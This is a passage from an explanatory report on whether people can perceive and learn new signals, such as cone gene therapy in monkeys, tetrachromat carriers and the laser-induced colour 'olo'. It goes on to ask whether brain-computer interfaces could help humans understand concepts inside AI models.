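Mancuso, Hauswirth and colleagues (2009), in *Gene therapy for red–green colour blindness in adult primates*, went further by treating adult monkeys whose brains had developed without the extra signal. Male squirrel monkeys have only two types of cone and cannot tell certain blue-greens and red-violets from grey. The team injected the monkeys behind the retina with a virus carrying the gene for the human red pigment. An estimated 15 to 36% of their middle-wavelength cones then made the new pigment along with their own, and responded to longer wavelengths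 than before.

The two monkeys in the main experiment had to touch a patch of coloured dots among grey ones to get juice. The dots varied in size and brightness, so the monkeys could find the patch only by its colour. In more than a year of testing before treatment, both monkeys failed with the critical colours even at full strength, and did not improve. About 20 weeks after the injections, both began to succeed. Their new colour vision was still there more than two years later, but it was coarser than that of a female that had three types of cone from birth. They needed colours about 0.08 units away from grey on a standard colour diagram, while she needed under 0.03.

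Mancuso and colleagues checked whether the monkeys had only become more sensitive to red. If so, they would still confuse some colour with grey, but a slightly different one than before. The team therefore tested blue-greens across the range where that colour could lie, and the monkeys distinguished all of them from grey. The monkeys could also tell blue-green from red-violet. Three other monkeys had received a faulty version of the treatment that did not change their cones' responses. The team tested the vision of one of them and found no change after a year, so the injection alone does not seem to explain the improvement.

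The brain may not have needed any new wiring. Suppose a nerve cell subtracts the response of a middle-wavelength cone from that of a short-wavelength cone. Grey and blue-green both give 5 − 5 = 0, so the monkey confuses them. After treatment, some middle-wavelength cones still respond to grey with 5 but to blue-green with only 3. Cells connected to those cones now give 0 for grey and 2 for blue-green, while their neighbours still give 0 for both, so the existing subtraction produces a second, independent signal. Mancuso and colleagues favour this kind of explanation because the monkeys improved around the time the new pigment becomes plentiful. *Plasticity in perception*, a review of colour vision, says it is still uncertain how far the brain used existing pathways and how far it recalibrated itself.

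It is unclear whether the monkeys gained a new dimension of experience. According to *Unsupervised Learning of Cone Spectral Classes from Natural Images*, a computational study, better discrimination does not necessarily mean that the brain represents colours with an added dimension. Mancuso and colleagues also say that they cannot know whether the animals have new sensations of red and green.

The same treatment has not yet had the same success in people. *Dyschromatopsia*, a review of therapies, reports that there is still no effective treatment for red-green colour blindness. The closest human evidence comes from achromatopsia, a rare disorder in which the cones don't work from birth. *A demonstration of cone function plasticity after gene therapy in achromatopsia* reports on four treated children aged 10 to 15, two of whom showed strong evidence of new cone signals in the visual cortex.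 This suggests that an older child's brain can sometimes receive a signal it has never had, but the treatment repaired a human sense rather than extending one.

### Women with four types of cone

About 12% of women carry a gene for a mild form of colour deficiency, in which one pigment has shifted towards another, as well as genes for the normal pigments. The same random silencing that produced the mixed mouse retina gives these women four types of cone instead of three, so they might see differences between lights that look identical to everyone else.

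Jordan, Deeb and colleagues (2010), in *The dimensionality of color vision in carriers of anomalous trichromacy*, recruited 31 women known to be carriers because their children had the color vision deficiency. Twenty-four of them carried the more common form. In the most demanding test, a woman saw three brief flashes, two of pure orange and one that mixed red and green, and had to pick the mixture. To people with three types of cone, a certain ratio of red to green looks just like the orange, and they slow down and make mistakes near that ratio.

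Almost all the carriers did the same. One woman, whom the researchers call cDa29, made no mistakes with any mixture and answered faster than the others, and she did so again two months later. She also passed a test with painted discs designed to look alike to people with normal vision and different to people with the deficiency, such as two of her sons. None of the 16 people in the comparison group could separate the two sets of discs. Three other carriers could, but they had made the usual mistakes with the flashes.

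The researchers found one such woman among 24 carriers of the common form. Only 18 of the 24 took the flash test and only nine took the disc test, so one in 24 is a poor estimate of how common this kind of vision is. *Tetrachromacy*, a later review, still describes cDa29 as the strongest candidate so far.

Even her case has another possible explanation. Her retina might be a patchwork, with normal cones in some places and shifted ones in others. She could then pick out any mixture by relying on whichever patches responded differently, without ever comparing all four types at one point. The light might then have looked blotchy to her, but when the researchers asked, she said it didn't.

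It is also unclear why so few carriers benefit. The normal middle- and long-wavelength pigments respond best to wavelengths about 27 nanometres apart, while cDa29's extra pigment lies about 12 nanometres from the long-wavelength one. A carrier with a gap of 11 nanometres showed nothing unusual, while one with a gap of only 4 could separate the discs, even though a wider gap should help because similar receptors give nearly the same signal. Jordan and colleagues suggest that in most carriers the strong normal red-green signal masks the extra one, or that the extra signal is too weak during development for the brain to develop a separate pathway for it.

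*What we can learn from nature to restore human vision*, a review of ways to repair or extend sight, uses these women to warn that adding receptors may not improve vision. The treated monkeys had an easier task than the women because they gained a comparison they had completely lacked. Most of the women already had a good red-green comparison and had to detect a small departure from it.

### A laser and the colour olo

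In *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025) changed the signals from the eye without changing its receptors. The middle-wavelength cones share their whole range with the other two types, so any natural light that excites them also excites at least one of the others. The researchers tried to excite only the middle-wavelength cones by aiming a laser at them one by one.

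The researchers first mapped between 1,000 and 2,000 cones in each participant's retina and identified each cone's type. During the experiment, they tracked the eye's constant small movements with infrared light and fired about 100,000 tiny pulses of visible laser light a second at the chosen cones. The participant saw a coloured square that appeared a little under twice as wide as the full moon, slightly to one side of where she was looking.

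Five people took part and made 222 colour matches. The researchers named the new colour "olo", and participants described it as teal, green or blue-green, but far more intense than usual. To test this, the team asked them to match olo with light of nearly a single wavelength, the purest colour that natural light can produce. Participants could do so only after adding white light to dilute olo, so it must lie outside the normal range of colours.

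When the researchers deliberately aimed the pulses two cones away from their targets, the square returned to the laser's ordinary colour. Participants could also identify the direction of a red line on an olo background, or which way a red dot was turning, but had to guess when the aim was off. These controls are good evidence that the effect came from hitting particular cells.

The experiment still fell well short of exciting one type of cone alone. Fong and colleagues estimate that the target cell absorbed only a third of the light that cones absorbed, and its neighbours absorbed the rest. Three of the five participants were co-authors who knew the purpose of the study, but not which condition they were seeing at any time.

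John Barbur, a vision scientist in London, told the Guardian that olo was not a new colour but a more saturated green. His objection is partly about what counts as a new colour, since everyone agrees that the participants saw something outside the normal range. But the brain still received only three kinds of signal, although in a proportion that never occurs naturally, and the participants could describe the result with familiar colour names. Seeing olo also did not let them distinguish any objects that had looked the same before. Fong and colleagues hope to make that possible later by making some cones behave as if they contained a fourth pigment.

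### New signals without new concepts

The experiments with mice, monkeys and the belt are good evidence that adults can learn to act on a signal they didn't grow up with, sometimes within weeks. How well they do depends on how different the signal is from those they already have, and probably on whether it changes in a regular way as they move.

But the added signals were simple. The belt supplies a single direction. A new cone pigment adds at most one number for each point in the scene, and so do the infrared signals that researchers have sent to animals' brains through electrodes. The camera systems supply more, but they show ordinary objects, which the users already knew by touch. An activation in a language model has thousands of numbers, and nobody knows in advance which combinations of them matter.

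More channels would not remove this difficulty. The monkeys only had to notice that one patch differed from grey, and the researchers had chosen the colours, arranged the dots and supplied juice as a reward. Someone learning a machine-only concept would have to work out which of many visible differences belong together, and in which circumstances. That requires teaching, as in the lessons from AlphaZero. A display can make such lessons possible by letting the learner perceive the relevant differences.

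## Brain-computer interfaces as a route to understanding

A display can only present information through senses that a person already has. A brain-computer interface is a device that records the brain's activity or stimulates it, and some people hope that such devices will eventually let computers exchange signals with the brain directly. Paralysed people already use experimental versions to type and move cursors. A more ambitious proposal is that healthy people use them to keep up with AI systems.

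### The case for merging with AI

Elon Musk made the best-known argument for this in 2017, soon after founding the implant company Neuralink, in interviews for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future (G-Rated Version)*. He expected AI to become far more intelligent than people, who would still be communicating with it by typing on a phone with two thumbs. He thought an AI that could exchange so little with people would act independently of them and might turn against them, but that with enough bandwidth (the amount of information a channel carries per second), it could become a third layer of the mind. When the interviewer objected that computers would still think much faster than people, Musk agreed that more bandwidth wouldn't solve every problem but called it a step in the right direction.

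Musk's argument for merging humans with AI is mainly about safety, and Erler and Müller (2025) note in *AI as IA* that it is unclear how the merger would work. But they also imagine people who "fundamentally understand AI because of their own integration with it", which is a much stronger claim than saying people could communicate with AI quickly.

Merge Labs, a newer company that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded, announced $252 million in funding in January 2026. Another co-founder, Alex Blania, said in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* that people need a way to use very capable AI to be more creative and "understand things better". He considers a device that helps with this to be as important as human-level AI. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes the more modest aim of giving anyone a natural way to interact with AI.

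Merge Labs plans to use ultrasound, which can reach many centimetres into the brain, together with proteins that would make neurons' activity easier to detect. Most of this technology isn't yet ready for use in a medical device. The company hasn't said how it would get the proteins into neurons, and no current gene therapy could spread them widely enough through the brain.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2000) imagined a world in which only some people have a direct connection of this kind. His story in Nature is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. These "metahumans" make the discoveries and share them by "digital neural transfer". Ordinary scientists receive translations that puzzle even the most brilliant of them, so they have turned to interpretation. They decipher old metahuman papers, take apart metahuman devices,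 and observe metahuman laboratories from a distance.

The ordinary scientists' situation resembles interpretability research, but an implant alone would not be enough to help them. Digital neural transfer works only in a brain that gene therapy has altered before its nerve cells form, so adults cannot be upgraded. Even if these scientists had a faster channel, their brains could not use what it carried. Researchers can partly test whether real brains have the same problem.

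### Recording from the brain

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. An electrode in the brain picks up spikes from the few neurons closest to it, and a decoder, usually a neural network, uses the spike counts to estimate the intended movement or word. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* describes a speech system from 2023 that counted spikes on 192 channels every 50 milliseconds. A neural network estimated which speech sounds the patient was trying to make, and a language model turned them into sentences. The system produced 62 words a minute and got 23.8% of them wrong.

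Later systems make fewer mistakes. Nicholas Card and colleagues reported in 2024 that a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, could converse at about 32 words a minute using 256 electrodes. The decoder got about 97% of his words right. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, and its first users have mainly used it to control a cursor.

Researchers often score cursor control in bits per second, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. *Chronically Stable, High‐Resolution Micro‐Electrocorticographic Brain‐Computer Interfaces for Real‐Time Motor Decoding* uses this formula:

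Bit rate = log₂ N × (S − F) / T

N is the number of targets on the screen, S and F are the numbers of successful and failed selections, and T is the time in seconds. The score is zero if failures outnumber successes. On a grid of 196 squares, each successful selection is worth about 7.6 bits. In *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click*, the man from Card's study averaged 2.90 bits a second on a grid of this size, equivalent to about 23 error-free selections a minute. Neuralink reported in 2024 that its first user had reached 8 bits a second, and that its own engineers scored about 10 with an ordinary mouse.

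Devices worn outside the head can be much slower. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* tested a headband against a mouse on a two-dimensional pointing task, using a slightly different measure. The headband reached 0.37 to 0.47 bits a second, and the mouse reached 4.78 to 5.39.

The speech and cursor implants record from areas that control movement, so they pick up what the user is trying to do. Signals from the rest of the brain would be harder to interpret, and recording more of the brain's activity doesn't necessarily reveal more of what a person wants to communicate. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that a word may be active in someone's brain because she is reading it, trying not to say it, or choosing between it and several others. Erin Kunz and colleagues found in 2025 that a speech implant could also decode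 some sentences that people only imagined saying. To protect private thoughts, they tested a system that stayed locked until the user imagined a password.

### Writing to the brain

An implant sends signals into the brain by passing small currents through its electrodes, which makes nearby neurons fire. When the electrodes are in the visual cortex, the person usually sees spots of light. In 2021, Eduardo Fernández and colleagues reported that a blind woman with 96 electrodes in her visual cortex could identify some letters and the boundaries of objects.

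Retinal implants have recently improved. Zheng and Meister wrote in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that after decades of effort, everyone with a retinal implant was still legally blind. In 2025, Frank Holz and colleagues reported results for a chip with 378 light-sensitive pixels, designed for people who have lost their central vision to macular degeneration. Of the 32 people tested after a year, 26 could read an eye chart meaningfully better. Most used the device at home to read letters, numbers or words.

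Implants can also produce sensations of touch. In 2021, Sharlene Flesher and colleagues stimulated the touch area of a paralysed man's brain when the robotic hand he was controlling pressed on an object. This cut his median time on a set of grasping tasks from 20.9 seconds to 10.2.

These devices can help patients greatly, but their signals are crude. An optic nerve has about a million fibres, while visual implants have at most a few hundred electrodes. The devices can produce sensations of light and touch, but nobody has yet used stimulation to give a person an abstract concept.

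### Ten bits a second

Musk assumes that a slow connection holds people back. Zheng and Meister argue that people themselves are slow because they act, perceive and think at only about 10 bits a second. Meister told The Transmitter that this rate amounts to roughly 10 yes-or-no decisions a second.

An expert typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of new information, so she produces about 10 bits a second. Differences in how hard she presses the keys don't count, because they don't change the text.

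Finger speed is not the main limit on how quickly a person can process information. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors inspect a scrambled Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold, and solve it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so a competitor has to take in about 65 bits during the inspection. In one record attempt, the inspection took about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second, even though it required little movement.

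The table combines the rates Zheng and Meister collected for ordinary activities with the rates of the implants described above and an earlier handwriting implant. The speech implant's rate assumes five characters per word and one bit per character, as for the typist.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
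| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |
| Handwriting implant | 1.5 |
| Cursor control through a speech implant | 2.9 |
| Speech implant at 62 words a minute | about 5 |

Ten bits a second is therefore a rough figure, and some activities are several times faster. But the senses take in far more. Zheng and Meister estimate that the cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, and the optic nerve up to about 100 million.

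An activation of 4,096 one-byte numbers contains 32,768 bits. At 10 bits a second, a person would need about 55 minutes to take it in, or 14 minutes at 40 bits a second. A 32-layer model that produces one such activation per layer for each token would produce 3,200 in a 100-token answer. At the slower rate, a person would need about 121 days without a break to take them all in.

These times apply to deliberate use, such as memorising the numbers or copying them out. The optic nerve could carry the whole activation in about a third of a millisecond. When a radiologist says that a bone is broken, her answer contains only a few bits, but it can depend on a large part of the scan. Someone might similarly learn to give a one-word answer that depends on thousands of numbers. People who learned to tell men's retinas from women's did this to a small extent.

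The estimate therefore counts against using an implant to state intentions or memorise facts much faster, but it doesn't rule out learning from rich signals. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, and suggest he could use a telephone instead. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that neural engineering may never get around this limit.

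### What the estimate leaves out

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", but said that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). People constantly correct their balance as they walk, without choosing each correction. Some kinds of understanding may also depend on unconscious processes, since people can recognise a face without knowing which details they relied on.

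In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a post for the implant maker Paradromics, Angle puts the limit at just under 50 bits a second instead of 10. That would cut the time for the activation to 11 minutes, still far too slow to follow a model as it works.

Jiang notes that researchers have measured these rates only in people using their natural bodies to perform set tasks. The brain might contain a faster stream of plans or meanings that people never express, and nobody knows how large it is. Jiang still expects diminishing returns from faster interfaces. Better electrodes can bypass damaged nerves and reduce errors, but the user still has to decide what to say and confirm that the device got it right.

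People might also learn far more from their senses than they can report. Zheng and Meister reply with the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly reorganised itself. If the kittens saw lines within a range of 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, their brains had to learn only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This is a weak reply, because there was very little to learn from the stripes. A radiologist who has looked at thousands of scans has presumably learned many more patterns, including some she can't describe.

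A short message can also convey a lot if the receiver already has the concepts, as with chess terms such as "fork". Ten bits are enough to pick one word from a list of 1,024. People who had learned a machine's concepts could therefore discuss them at an ordinary speed, but a faster connection wouldn't by itself teach anyone what those concepts mean.

### Rats that learned to use infrared

Adult animals can also learn to use unfamiliar signals sent directly to the brain. In 2013, Eric Thomson, Rafael Carra and Miguel Nicolelis fixed an infrared detector to each rat's head and connected it to electrodes in the part of the cortex that processes touch from the whiskers. Stronger infrared light produced more frequent stimulation. To get water, the rats had to find the port that was emitting the light.

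At first, the animals scratched their faces as if something had touched them. After about four weeks of training, they swept their heads from side to side to find the source of the signal. Neurons in the area still responded to the whiskers, so the new signal had not replaced the old one.

In 2016, Hartmann, Thomson and colleagues gave rats four detectors facing different directions, and the rats learned to locate the light in less than four days. They learned faster when the detectors' arrangement matched the brain's map of the whiskers. When the researchers changed which detector controlled which electrode, trained rats immediately did worse.

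In a 2015 study by Maria Dadarlat, Joseph O'Doherty and Philip Sabes, monkeys learned a more elaborate code, in which stimulation through eight electrodes in the touch area of the brain indicated the direction and distance from the monkey's hand to an invisible target. The monkeys first received this stimulation together with moving dots on a screen that gave the same information. They later learned to reach the target using the stimulation alone, and were more accurate with both signals than with either one.

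The monkeys learned the code because it varied with something they could already see, even though the researchers had not tried to imitate a natural sensation. This might also work for some machine patterns, but it requires a familiar signal that varies in the same way, and a concept that only machines have may not have one.

### Patterns that neurons do not easily produce

Other researchers have studied which patterns of activity a brain can learn to produce. Suppose the firing rates of two neurons always rise and fall together, so that they are (10, 10), (20, 20) or (30, 30). A decoder adds the two rates and subtracts 40 to set the velocity of a cursor. The pattern (30, 30) moves the cursor right at a speed of 20, (10, 10) moves it left at the same speed, and (20, 20) keeps it still.

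If researchers reverse the directions, a monkey can regain control by using its familiar patterns differently. But if they make the cursor's speed depend on the difference between the two rates, the familiar patterns all give a speed of 0. To move the cursor, the monkey has to produce a new pattern, such as (30, 10).

Patrick Sadtler and colleagues did a larger version of this experiment in 2014. They recorded the activity of about 90 neurons or small groups of neurons in the motor cortex of two monkeys, which moved a cursor by changing that activity. Because the neurons tended to vary together, the researchers could describe most of their shared activity with 10 numbers instead of 90. They used the term "intrinsic manifold" for the set of patterns that these 10 numbers can describe.

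Partway through a session, the researchers changed the decoder. Within the day, the monkeys learned to control the new decoder well if they could do so with patterns inside the manifold, but they improved little if they needed patterns outside it. Both kinds of change had disrupted their control by about the same amount at first. Matthew Golub and colleagues later found that the monkeys learned quickly by reusing the same patterns for different movements, as in the example with reversed directions.

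In 2019, Emily Oby and colleagues gave monkeys more time, training them gradually over several days to use decoders that required patterns outside the manifold. The monkeys improved and began to produce new patterns. Because the decoder converted the recorded activity directly into cursor movement, the researchers could show that these patterns caused the improvement.

Existing connections therefore made some patterns hard to learn in a day but not impossible to learn. The grandmasters may have faced something similar with AlphaZero's unfamiliar combinations of ideas, but this is only an analogy. In the monkey experiments, a small part of the motor cortex controlled a cursor, and the animals could see immediately whether an attempt had worked. Nobody has shown that learning an abstract concept has the same limits or takes a similar amount of time.

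### What an implant could add

Wait But Why describes four levels of access to knowledge through a brain implant. Its author worked them out with the technologist Ramez Naam. At the first level, the answer to a question appears as text in the mind's eye. At the second, a person just knows the answer after a short delay, and at the third, she knows it as soon as she wants it. At the fourth, she understands something complex, and could discuss the themes of *Moby Dick* as if she had read it. Naam thought all four were possible, but that the fourth would take a very long time to achieve, if it ever happened.

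The first three levels would save time, but they deliver facts that a person could already look up. She would need something like the fourth level to grasp a machine-only concept, because she lacks the concepts to understand a statement about it. No existing experiment shows how to provide that level.

Jiang argues that a physical skill cannot be uploaded like a file. A pianist's brain activity suits her own hands, muscles and way of correcting errors, so copying it into someone else's brain would not make that person a pianist. Jiang leaves open whether abstract knowledge has the same problem. Two pianists at least have similarly structured brains, whereas a language model's activations have no known counterpart in a human brain.

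Perhaps the closest anyone has come to putting a distinction into people's brains without showing it to them is a 2011 experiment by Kazuhisa Shibata and colleagues, which used a scanner instead of an implant. They asked people to make a disc on a screen grow by any mental effort that worked. The disc grew when activity in the person's visual cortex resembled the pattern for stripes at a particular angle. After several days of training, participants were better at recognising stripes at that angle, although they had seen none during the training and didn't know what they had been learning.

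A machine might likewise train someone to use a distinction that nobody can explain to her. But Shibata and colleagues knew which brain pattern to reward because they had already measured people's responses to the stripes. If no person has a given machine concept, researchers have no human brain pattern for that concept to measure.

An implant might be more useful as part of an ordinary lesson. Jiang suggests that interfaces could help people learn skills faster through richer feedback and quicker correction of errors. For instance, a tutor like the one Kim and colleagues imagine might use brain recordings to detect when a student's attention had lapsed, then repeat an example. The tutor would still need a good way to teach the concept.

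### The model between brain and machine

An advanced interface would probably need a second AI system to translate between the brain and the AI that a person wanted to understand. *OpenAI Invests in Merge Labs to Advance Brain Computer Interfaces* reports that OpenAI expects AI to interpret users' intentions from limited and noisy neural signals. People would then have to trust a translating system whose workings might be hard to interpret. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* raises this problem for devices that adjust brain stimulation automatically, because neither the patient nor the doctor can see why a deep network made a particular decision.

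The language model in a speech implant tends to produce likely words, so a wrong sentence can look as natural as a correct one. The user can reject it because she knows what she was trying to say. Someone receiving an unfamiliar concept from a machine would have no such check. Even if the translator produced the same feeling whenever a certain feature was active, the feeling could give her a false idea of what the feature represented. The natural language autoencoder that rebuilt activations from mostly false descriptions had the same weakness.

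Close integration could make such errors harder to notice. Wait But Why suggests that when someone's AI layer solved a problem, she would think "Aha! I got it" instead of crediting the AI. She might then mistake the AI's answer for her own insight, even if she couldn't give any reasons for it.

Erler and Müller describe a common distinction between enhancing a person and giving her a tool. A calculator gives her the right answer to a multiplication but doesn't improve her own mathematical ability. A defender of merging could reply with the extended mind thesis of Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in 1998 that a person's memory can include a notebook she always relies on. If so, an AI layer could be part of her mind, and whatever it understood would count as her understanding.

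But calling the AI part of the person wouldn't make its concepts any clearer to her biological brain. To find out whether she had learned a concept herself, researchers could switch off the AI and test her on new cases, as they would with a display.
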